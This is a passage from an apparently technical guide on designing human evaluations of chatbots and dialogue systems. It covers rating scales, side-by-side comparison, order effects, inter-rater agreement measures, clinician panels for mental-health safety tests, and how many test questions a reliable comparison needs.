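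Scoring each turn can also reveal trends that are lost in a single final score. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people judge replies in a negotiation training exercise. Each of the 23 turns had two replies, one written by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and one by human scriptwriters. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the model's scores fell by about 0.03 points per turn relative to the scriptwriters', or roughly 0.6 over the whole dialogue. But the scoring was tiring, so after a pilot the team split the turns into two sessions and gave each participant only one.

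### Live conversations and continuous scales

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tried to get reliable scores from people who talk to one system at a time. Each crowdworker chose a topic, sent a chatbot at least ten messages and then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with each of seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or that it was repetitive. Only the two ends of the scale were labelled. Each worker did this with six chatbots, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which.

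The team included one of the six chatbots to catch careless workers. It replied with random lines from old dialogues in which a program had replaced some words with words from elsewhere. The team kept only workers who rated this chatbot significantly lower than the other five. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second, 139 of 248 did. The check does not require workers to agree with one another, and it catches those who give everything a high score. An expert panel could similarly include one plainly bad dialogue, but a study with four clinicians can hardly discard one of them. If a clinician failed the check, it would be better to go over the instructions again.

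The team then standardised the scores by subtracting each worker's own mean and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. If a severe worker gives three chatbots 20, 30 and 40 and a lenient one gives them 60, 70 and 80, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1. The method is fair only if the workers have scored comparable sets of chatbots. Otherwise it treats a worker who happened to be given the worst chatbots as severe.

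The overall scores of ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. When the team prescribed the topic instead of letting the worker choose it, the scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run. So prescribing topics, which any study with fixed test questions must do, did not noticeably change the ranking.

These correlations are high partly because the ten chatbots differed greatly. They also rest on a lot of data, since each chatbot had more than 100 usable conversations in the first run. Ji and colleagues also report a stricter test, in which they checked whether both runs led to the same conclusion about whether two chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level. The conclusions matched for 82% of pairs.

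The 0–100 scale may have helped. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, gave the same kind of task to four groups of 40 crowdworkers, who judged single replies from three chatbots for readability and coherence. One group used a six-point scale. Two groups gave any number from 0 to 999, with a human-written reply as the reference point. For one of these groups the reference was always worth 100, and for the other a program calculated its value. The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst. Agreement, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, came out as follows:

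| Method | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Free number, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Free number, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The groups with the finer scale also had a reference value, so the experiment does not show that a 100-point scale without a reference would beat a five-point scale with a well-described example for each point. The reference value may also have made readability and coherence harder to tell apart. Scores for the two criteria correlated at only 0.1 on the six-point scale, but at 0.79 and 0.77 in the two groups with a reference value. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just been shown. If so, the scorers agreed more partly because they all stayed close to the same number. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports an earlier finding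 that collecting each criterion in a separate task reduces overlap between criteria but costs more.

### What side-by-side judgement gains and loses

The main argument for side-by-side judgement is that people are better at comparing two things than at rating one on a scale. A scorer who is unsure whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 may still be sure that it is better than the one beside it.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two replies for helpfulness, then say which they preferred and how strongly. The two kinds of judgement largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of preference. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so the side-by-side comparison recorded differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to capture.

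In what looks like a stronger case, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in average ratings between the model and the scriptwriters on five of six criteria, yet most participants preferred the scriptwriters' reply in 20 of the 23 turns. The contrast may be smaller than it seems, because the statistical analysis allowed the gap in ratings to change from turn to turn. The lack of a significant difference may therefore apply to the start of the dialogue and not to its average. Participants also chose their preferred reply by how well it fitted, which was not one of the six criteria.

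In the ABC-Eval study, side-by-side judgement found fewer differences between chatbots than any other method. When the difference is clear, though, people can agree well even on long recordings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) collected human comparisons of whole phone-style conversations about flight bookings, in which four current voice systems and a human agent handled the same 40 tasks. Individual raters agreed with the others 84% of the time on which agent had done the task better and 87% on which sounded more human. These figures leave out tied pairs, which were about a third of all pairs for the first question and a quarter for the second. The paper found no clear advantage in having language-model judges compare conversations side by side.

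Side-by-side judgement doesn't record how well each system did. Suppose the experts in the invented example had only picked the better dialogue on each question. In the tally of five wins to two, A's two-point lead on question 5 would count the same as its half-point lead on question 6. Question 8 would be recorded as a tie, with no sign that both systems scored only 2.0, which someone deciding whether either system is good enough to use would need to know.

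A single overall preference can also hide an important difference on one criterion. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked GPT-5.6 to answer people in distress either as a friend or as a therapist. When answering as a friend, it was more likely to endorse the person's own view of events, which could entrench that view. Members of the public found the two styles about equally helpful and desirable. By majority vote, they recognised only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The study covers single replies, but the same could easily happen with whole dialogues. Asking for a side-by-side choice on each criterion helps only if the conversations test that criterion. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people compare 28 models, two at a time, in conversations on topics of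 their own choice. Only 10% of overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, probably because most of these conversations gave neither model a chance to behave unsafely.

That study also shows a difficulty with comparing two systems live. Participants typed each message once, and it went to both models. Petrova and colleagues chose this because separate conversations soon diverge, which makes it unclear whether the scorer prefers a model or the direction its conversation took. But a shared message may answer a question that only one model had asked. In Smith and colleagues' turn-by-turn method, the losing system has to continue from the other system's reply. Neither method shows how both systems would have handled a conversation from start to finish. Finished transcripts of separate conversations do show this, but they bring back the problem of divergence.

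Workload is a drawback of side-by-side judgement when there are many systems. With *k* systems there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five systems make 10 pairs and 28 make 378. Comparing every pair of five systems on eight questions takes 80 comparisons, so scorers would read 160 dialogues, rather than the 40 they would read if they scored each system separately. *HEART* (2026), which compared 16 language models and human writers on 300 emotional-support dialogues, needed 42,000 comparisons.

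Researchers can avoid some of this work by not comparing every pair. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B beats C twice as often as it loses, the model predicts that A will beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Petrova and colleagues used a version that allows ties and a program that kept choosing the pairs whose outcome was least certain. The prediction can fail if the systems are good at different things, so that A beats B on accuracy and C beats A on warmth.

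When a panel of experts compares two systems, a good design is to show both outputs together but ask for a separate score for each on every criterion. The best evidence comes from translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two side by side, or choose the better of two. When the same error occurred in two translations from Chinese, the translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. For translations into German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Agreement between translators (Krippendorff's alpha) also rose, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese and from 0.23 to 0.36 for German. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors in single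 ones, but agreement was only 0.24 for both language pairs. So most of the benefit came from marking errors with both texts in view, not from choosing between them. Dialogues are much longer than the passages in that study, and the benefit may shrink when a scorer cannot see both at once.

### Order effects

Order can affect scores in either design. When two outputs appear together, their positions may matter. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) studied a change at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, which in August 2009 began listing equally scored answers in random order instead of by age. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random.

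Such effects are hard to recognise afterwards. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later reply may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second reply, but they can't show which explanation is right, because the annotators could see both replies when they gave those ratings too.

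When scorers judge one output at a time, the previous output can influence the next score. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective than they otherwise would have. Similarly, an average dialogue may look good after three bad ones.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the order in which the two systems appear. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for running human evaluations, does this by default in side-by-side tasks. Shuffling is enough over thousands of comparisons, but it may not be over eight. If a coin toss decides the order for each of eight questions, there is a 29% chance that one of the systems will appear first at least six times. Suppose that the two systems are equally good and that scorers choose whichever comes first 60% of the time. A system that comes first on six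 questions would then win 4.4 of the eight on average, instead of 4. It is safer to put each system first on exactly four questions, chosen at random. If two experts judge every pair, they can see it in opposite orders.

When three systems are scored one at a time, each should appear equally often in first, second and third place. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a Latin square, achieve this. But in these orders B always comes right after A unless it comes first, so if A is very good, B will seem worse by comparison. Adding the reversed orders, CBA, ACB and BAC, solves this problem. Six scorers or six test questions are enough to use every order once.

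The same method can balance larger parts of a study. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), participants solved reasoning problems and graded solutions. The researchers used a Latin square to ensure that nobody saw the same problem in two tasks, and half of the participants did the grading first. Balancing spreads the effect of order evenly over the systems, so order can still affect individual scores and add scatter, but it doesn't favor any one system.

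## How far expert scorers agree

A dialogue's score also depends on who gives it. To find out how much, researchers have two or more people score the same dialogues and calculate their agreement. Several formulas measure agreement, and they can give very different results for the same scores.

Four dialogues from the invented table show how different. On questions 2, 4, 5 and 7, System A's average scores are 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Suppose that the two experts behind those averages gave these scores:

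| Test question | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

The two experts rank the dialogues in the same order, but the second always scores them one point lower. *Severity* is a scorer's habit of marking consistently lower or higher than others. These two experts agree only if a difference in severity doesn't count as disagreement.

### What each measure ignores

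The *percentage match* is the share of pairs of scores that are identical, here 0%. It is easy to understand, but a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. It also doesn't correct for matches that happen by luck, which can be common. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 150 answers from a maternal-health assistant, and 147 met the standard for acceptance. Two scorers who each accepted 98% of answers at random would match 96% of the time.

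*Krippendorff's alpha* allows for luck. It compares the disagreement between scorers with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the scores among the dialogues:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Alpha also depends on how researchers count disagreement. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha for the four dialogues is −0.27. If disagreement is the squared distance between scores, the average observed disagreement is 1, since the experts are always one point apart. Two scores drawn at random from the eight have an average squared distance of 1.71, so alpha is 1 − 1/1.71, or 0.42. Alpha works with any number of scorers and with missing scores. But like Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss's kappa for more than two scorers, it can be low when nearly all scores are the same, as on the cyberbullying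 scales described earlier.

*Gwet's AC1* estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. The choice between them matters a great deal in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Three licensed clinicians judged whether replies met yes-or-no criteria. On the criteria about not moralising, about 90% of judgements were "met", and pairs of clinicians agreed 85.9% of the time. Both coefficients have the form (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa estimates chance agreement as 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives a coefficient of about 0.2. AC1 estimates it as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives 0.83.

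Rein and colleagues consider AC1 the more faithful summary here. But two scorers who each say "yes" at random 90% of the time would match 82% of the time. AC1 gives a lower figure for chance agreement because it assumes that scorers guess only on hard cases, and nobody can check this from the scores alone. It is safest to print the percentage match and the share of "yes" answers beside either coefficient.

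*AC2* extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit when scores are close, so the result depends on how much credit the researchers allow. If a one-point difference on a five-point scale earns 75% credit, AC2 for the four dialogues is 0.48. If credit is based on squared distance, a one-point difference earns 94% and AC2 is 0.82.

The *intraclass correlation* is a measure of reliability. It divides the variance of the scores into three parts: *D* for differences between dialogues, *S* for differences in severity and *E* for everything else. There are two main forms:

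absolute = *D* / (*D* + *S* + *E*)

severity-adjusted = *D* / (*D* + *E*).

Each expert's four scores have a variance of 0.67, which is *D*. The experts' averages are 4 and 3, whose variance is 0.5, which is *S*. No variance is left over, so *E* is 0. The absolute form is 0.67 / 1.17 = 0.57, and the severity-adjusted form is 1.

| Measure | Result for the four dialogues |
|---|---|
| Percentage match | 0% |
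| Krippendorff's alpha, all mismatches equal | −0.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.42 |
| Gwet's AC2, 75% credit for a one-point miss | 0.48 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute | 0.57 |
| Gwet's AC2, 94% credit for a one-point miss | 0.82 |
| Intraclass correlation, severity-adjusted | 1.00 |

If both experts score every dialogue from both systems, the stricter expert lowers both averages equally and the gap between the systems stays the same. The severity-adjusted measure of agreement is then the relevant one. The absolute measure matters if the stricter expert scores mostly one system's dialogues, though a study can prevent this by assigning dialogues evenly or correct for it by rescaling the scores. It also matters if a system must reach a fixed pass mark.

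The intraclass correlation also depends on which dialogues the experts score. Suppose the same two experts, still one point apart, gave System B its averages of 3.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on questions 1, 4, 5 and 6. These dialogues differ more in quality, so *D* rises to 1.67 and the absolute form to 0.77. A panel that scores only good systems will therefore look less reliable than one that scores both good and bad systems.

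### What averaging several scorers adds

Averaging leaves the differences between dialogues as they were but partly cancels the scorers' errors. If *k* scorers make independent errors, the error variance of their average is 1/*k* of a single scorer's. A single scorer's reliability *r* is the real share of the variance, so the error share is 1 − *r*, and the reliability of the average is

*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*] = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

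This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. With the audiology study's 0.57 for one scorer, it gives 2 × 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.73 for two, as the study reported.

The formula overstates how much averaging helps if scorers' errors are not independent. If two clinicians learned the same questionable rule in the same clinic, averaging their scores does not remove the error it causes. The same is true of errors shared by scorers who talk before they score.

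### Eighteen criteria and 1,053 evaluations

Müller and colleagues measured agreement among crowdworkers who rated 200 text conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers had to imagine themselves as the person looking for a film and rate each conversation on 18 statements from a questionnaire for recommender chatbots, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each worker read ten conversations, one of them known to be bad. The team dropped seven of the 124 workers for failing to notice the bad one, missing attention checks or finishing impossibly fast. That left 1,053 evaluations, between four and eight per conversation.

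The team fitted two statistical models. The simpler one-way model treats all variation except differences between dialogues as error. The other estimates each worker's severity separately. The table shows some of the 18 criteria.

| Criterion | One scorer, one-way model | One scorer, severity modelled | Average of about five scorers, severity modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
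| Satisfaction | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Novelty | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Explainability | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the column before it. Because the number of scorers varied, the formula uses the harmonic mean, 5.14. For accuracy, this gives 5.14 × 0.30 / (1 + 4.14 × 0.30) = 0.69, and the same calculation raises humanness from 0.12 to 0.41.

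The one-way model gave zero for 17 of the 18 criteria. Müller and colleagues attribute this to severity, which they say hid the agreement until they modelled it. That explanation doesn't fit their formula, which still counts severity as error in the figures of 0.12 to 0.30. Those figures correspond to the absolute form above, so the two models should give similar results, as they do for transparency. Krippendorff's alpha also counts severity as disagreement, yet it was between 0.14 and 0.28. The zeros are more likely to come from a failure in fitting the one-way model than to reflect how the workers scored. A figure that did adjust for severity would be at least as high as those in the third column, and higher wherever workers differed in severity.

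The low figures for a single scorer look real. By a common rule of thumb that the paper uses, reliability below 0.5 is poor and above 0.75 is good. The reliability of one worker's ratings was poor on all 18 criteria, and averaging five workers' ratings made it moderate on 15 but good on none. More careful scorers might do better, since the typical worker spent 23 minutes reading ten conversations and giving 180 ratings, which is less than eight seconds per rating. The workers were also rating conversations between two people rather than with a chatbot, and all the conversations were about films.

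### The halo effect

A *halo effect* occurs when one overall impression influences the scores on all criteria. To look for one, Müller and colleagues averaged the workers' scores for each conversation and calculated how strongly the criteria were correlated. Thirteen of the 18 criteria fell into three strongly correlated groups: satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase; user control, adaptability and attentiveness; and accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency. The groups were also related to one another, and the team concludes that the workers were mostly reporting a single impression of quality.

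Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability may be less distinct from the other criteria than their weaker correlations suggest. These five also had the lowest reliability, though novelty tied with two other criteria, and noisy scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. Even if humanness and accuracy were the same quality, and workers' errors on the two were unrelated, the average scores would correlate at only about √(0.41 × 0.69) = 0.53.

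The grouping also doesn't prove a halo effect, because a person who recommends the right film probably leaves the other person more satisfied. To separate the two explanations, a study could assign each criterion to different scorers. If accuracy and satisfaction then correlate much less, even after allowing for ordinary disagreement between scorers, the missing part of the correlation came from the scorers' overall impressions.

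Müller and colleagues recommend using a few stable criteria, such as satisfaction and usefulness. This makes sense for a study that needs one overall measure, but it is poor advice for a safety study, which cannot drop a criterion just because people find it hard to judge.

### Do experts agree more than other people?

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024), by the team behind ABC-Eval, compared four groups of scorers using the same 400 conversations with four chatbots from 2020–21. The groups were students who had held the conversations, other students who only read them, crowdworkers, and three chatbot developers who had not built any of the four systems. All used the same instructions and eight criteria.

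The developers agreed more than the other groups did. On whole-dialogue ratings of overall quality, alpha was 0.61 among developers, 0.46 among the students who only read and 0.29 among crowdworkers. On emotional understanding, it was 0.59, 0.17 and 0.26, in the same order. Grammaticality was an exception, with an alpha of only 0.16 among developers. The developers' figures come from 25 conversations that two of them scored, and all three developers had worked together on another chatbot, so they may have shared opinions as well as expertise.

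Agreement between groups was rarely above 0.5, but groups that disagreed about single conversations could still find similar gaps between chatbots. Finch and colleagues measured these gaps in standard deviations and compared them across groups. For all groups except the developers, the gaps in ratings were usually within 0.2 standard deviations of one another. Side-by-side choices varied more between groups.

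The developers saw larger gaps than any other group on seven of the eight rated criteria. For grammaticality, their average gap was 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 in the other groups. Sample size is probably not the main reason. Small samples exaggerate such gaps, and the developers rated only 177 conversations, but the students who only read conversations rated 228 and showed no similar increase. Experts may notice faults that other people miss, or judge the same faults more harshly. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users would think.

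### Clinicians as scorers, 2025–26

Agreement among professionals can vary, as a pilot of VERA-MH shows. VERA-MH is a safety test from Spring Health, a mental-health company, for chatbots that talk with people at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations on five criteria after limited training. At least three clinicians read each conversation. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 43% of the time overall, ranging from 36% on whether the chatbot took appropriate action to 48% on whether it detected the risk.

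For the next study, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 new conversations, with three clinicians rating each. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports an alpha of 0.77. That can't be compared directly with the pilot's 43% match rate, but both papers give enough detail for a rough conversion. In the later study, 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings differed, so 83% matched. The four ratings were used fairly evenly, and shuffling them would produce matches about 28% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is therefore (0.83 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.76, close to the reported alpha. In the pilot, 46% of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice", 7% were "actively damaging" and most of the rest were in one middle category. Shuffling those would produce matches roughly 40% of the time, so the pilot's 43% was little better than chance.

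Agreement improved greatly between the two studies, but training was only one of the changes. The team also revised the scoring guide, turned it into a form with 30 defined items and simulated new conversations. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared workplace rules may have raised agreement.

Even with an alpha of 0.77, the most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This happens because the worst item decides the rating for the whole criterion, so one clinician who spots a missing crisis number can move that rating from the top of the scale to the bottom.

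The same clinicians can agree well on one task and hardly at all on another. Three clinicians reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.64 on the yes-or-no criteria in *DistressBench*, which clinicians had edited for each scenario. Rein and colleagues also asked them to rate 492 replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether each was fit to send. Kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The team had hoped to use these ratings to track how safety changed from turn to turn, but withdrew them. Without knowing how often the ratings matched, it is hard to say how much of the low kappa came from nearly all replies getting the same rating. Still, the team plans to add worked examples and a procedure for settling disagreements before trying again, which suggests that the broad question left too much to each clinician's judgment.

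For *SAFE-Teen*, the test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, Mock and colleagues held two calibration rounds, with 10 conversations in the first and 20 in the second. Alpha among the clinicians was 0.55 for the two rounds combined. The clinicians found it hard to tell a partly met criterion from a missed one. They also disagreed about how actively a chatbot should ask about risk, since its questions might introduce worries the teenager didn't have. The team says the rounds helped align the ratings, but the combined figure doesn't show by how much.

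### Training, calibration and adjudication

These studies suggest a procedure that a small panel can follow:

1. Set aside practice dialogues that will not count in the comparison. Include bad replies and examples of each system's usual style. In practice rounds for VERA-MH, clinicians were less consistent on chatbots that wrote longer replies covering several things at once.
2. Have every scorer rate the same practice dialogues alone and note which turn decided each score. Mock and colleagues' clinicians did this, which makes it easier to see whether two people noticed different things or judged the same thing differently.
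3. Calculate agreement for each criterion, and each scorer's average. An average well below everyone else's points to severity. Two camps on one criterion suggest that the guide allows two readings.
4. Discuss the disagreements and change the guide. If the panel only settles the scores for the practice dialogues, the same problem will come back with the next one.
5. Repeat with new dialogues, because better agreement on the old ones may only show that people remember the discussion.
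6. Score the real dialogues alone, without knowing which system wrote them, and check agreement at intervals. Bentley and colleagues did this after every 30 conversations to catch drift, a gradual change in how people apply the guide. Alpha was 0.81 on the first 30 and 0.77 on all 90.
7. Settle the remaining disagreements, or adjudicate them, by a rule chosen in advance.

The simplest way to combine numerical scores is to average them. For categories, Bentley and colleagues used the majority choice of three clinicians and let the psychologist among them decide if all three differed, which happened in one of 450 cases. Another 113 cases split two to one. The psychologist was outvoted in seven of these, compared with about 38 expected if each clinician had been equally likely to be the odd one out.

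A majority vote can hide a serious warning. If two clinicians rate a reply "best practice" and the third reports dangerous advice, the third may be right. Researchers would do better to send such cases back to all three with the relevant turn marked. They should still keep the original scores and calculate agreement from them, because scores revised after discussion will agree more than independent ones would.

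### When disagreement is not a mistake

Some disagreements come from slips, such as overlooking a sentence in a long reply. A scorer who rereads the dialogue will usually correct them, and averaging scores reduces their effect.

Some disagreements between scorers come from the scoring guide. In *DistressBench*, the clinicians agreed least often, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had identified the person's distress. Rein and colleagues checked whether subtle cases were the cause, but agreement was lower when the person stated their distress openly (74.0%) than when they did not (79.3%). Agreement was also no higher on criteria that quoted the person's words. The remaining explanation was that the guide did not specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could show understanding by acting on it, which an added sentence could settle.

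The disagreement in *SAFE-Teen* over asking teenagers about risk is harder to settle. Mock and colleagues attribute the disagreement that remained after calibration to different values, priorities and clinical backgrounds. They base this explanation partly on earlier research and did not test it. One way to test it would be to have each clinician rescore some of the dialogues a few weeks later. If the clinicians disagree because their values differ, they should repeat their earlier scores and still differ from their colleagues, whereas slips would make their own scores change.

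If experts disagree because their values differ, training them to give the same score raises agreement by removing information about that difference. A panel that splits evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one that unanimously gives a 3, but the split means half the profession might object to the reply. In such cases, the study should report how many experts took each side.

Scorers can also agree closely while measuring the wrong thing. If they simply counted the words in each reply, they would agree almost perfectly. Length may have affected the *DistressBench* results. Three language models did the main scoring and were checked against the clinicians. They agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another. But longer replies to the same scenario tended to meet more criteria, and the top system, Muse Spark 1.2, typically wrote 747 words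 when the median system wrote 320. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may go too far, since naming a crisis line or making a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

Rein and colleagues also checked whether the replies clinicians would send met more of the criteria. By each clinician's own scoring, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and those they would not send met 58.2%. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Since the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies were fit to send, it is unclear whether the criteria leave out something important or the question about sending was too vague to show a stronger link.

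## Why a few dialogues give a noisy comparison

Even scorers who agreed perfectly could pick the wrong system from eight dialogues. The questions might happen to suit the weaker system, or the better system might give an unusually poor answer.

### The parts of a score

The score that one person gives to one dialogue starts from the average over all systems, questions and scorers. Seven things then move it up or down:

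| Part of the score | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's level | System A is generally better than System B |
| The question's difficulty | Every system does badly on a question about a rare drug interaction |
| System-by-question interaction | A is better on medical questions and B on legal ones |
| Chance in generating the dialogue | A gives a worse answer when someone asks the same question again |
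| Severity | One scorer gives every dialogue half a point less than colleagues do |
| System-by-scorer interaction | One scorer particularly likes B's brief style |
| Leftover error | A scorer overlooks a sentence, or gives a 3 today and would give a 4 tomorrow |

Someone choosing between two systems wants to know each system's level. Everything else in the table is noise for that comparison, although the scorers' severity cancels out if the same scorers mark both systems' dialogues.

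Question 5 in the invented data shows how hard the parts are to separate. A scored 3.5 on it and B scored 1.5. The mean of all 16 scores is 3.25, and A's mean is 0.25 higher. The two scores on question 5 average 2.5, so the question looks 0.75 points harder than usual. Given A's level and the question's difficulty, we would expect A to score 3.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 2.75. A scored 0.75 points above that, and B scored 0.75 points below its expected 2.25. The question may suit A, A may have been lucky, or the experts may like A's style. We can't separate these explanations with only one dialogue per system and question. We would need several dialogues from the same question and several scores for the same dialogue.

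Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, collected such repeats for voice agents, which handle phone calls such as a request to rebook a flight. A program played the caller. For four of the systems, the team ran each of 213 scenarios five times and ran the automatic judges three times on every conversation. They then divided up the variance in each system's scores:

| Measure | Scenario | Repeating the conversation | Rerunning the judge |
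|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to policies and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Moving the call forward | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Saying names and codes correctly | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |
| Transcribing key details (two systems) | 20–26% | 68–72% | 5.5–8% |
| Task completion (no judge needed) | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |

In all but one case, a system's scores varied more between attempts at the same scenario than between scenarios. For example, GPT-Realtime-1.5, one of the better systems, met the accuracy standard at least once in five attempts on 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row averaged only 28%.

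These shares show what can vary, but another study should not simply adopt them. The simulated caller may have caused some of the variation between attempts, although it followed a fixed decision tree and the team reran the 12% of conversations in which it had gone wrong. The judge's share measures only how much the same program's scores vary when it repeats a judgement. Human judges also differ in severity and personal taste, so a panel's share could well be larger.

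The scenario's share of the variance also mixes a scenario's general difficulty with how much that difficulty differs between systems (the system-by-question interaction), because the team analysed each system separately. In another analysis, Bogavelli and colleagues compared the systems on the same scenarios and found that this interaction made up 4–18% of the total variance, with a median of 11%.

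### A half-point lead on different questions

Suppose that A and B had each answered a different set of eight questions and received the scores in the invented table. The variance of a mean is the variance of the scores divided by their number, here 1.0/8, so each system's mean has a standard error of √(1.0/8) = 0.35. Luck with one set of questions has nothing to do with luck with the other, so the two variances add up:

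standard error of the difference = √(1.0/8 + 1.0/8) = 0.5.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for comparing systems whose developers used different questions. A's lead of 0.5 equals one standard error.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. In a large study, it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With only eight scores per system, the variance itself is uncertain, so the multiplier comes from Student's *t* distribution and is larger, at 2.14. The interval is therefore 0.5 ± 2.14 × 0.5, or −0.57 to 1.57, which means A could be better by about a point and a half, or B by about half a point.

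The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the systems were equally good. Here it is 0.33, so about one in three such studies of two equally good systems would show a gap of half a point or more.

Now suppose A really is half a point better. The measured difference would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so the weaker system would score higher in about 16% of studies.

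Many evaluations calculate 95% intervals with a multiplier of 1.96, whatever their sample size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this on simulated pass-or-fail scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, were also too narrow.

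The problem is most obvious when a system has a perfect record, such as passing a safety check in all eight dialogues. The scores don't vary, so the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 68% to 100%. Scores on a 1-to-5 scale usually cause less trouble, and the *t* multiplier corrects for much of it, but eight scores of 5 would also give an interval with no width.

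### How many questions are enough

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. *Power* is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size, where "detects" usually means getting a p-value below 0.05. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

The number of questions needed follows from two steps. In a large study, the measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so in 80% of studies, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. That is the *minimum detectable difference*. With a variance of *v* for each system and a true difference of *d*, the number of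 questions per system is

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *v* / *d*².

For the invented data, with *v* = 1.0 and *d* = 0.5, *n* is about 63. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a point would take about 251. The table shows what different numbers of questions achieve if A is really half a point better:

| Questions per system | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval | Power | Chance that B comes out ahead |
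|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | ±1.07 | 15% | 16% |
| 32 | 0.25 | ±0.50 | 50% | 2% |
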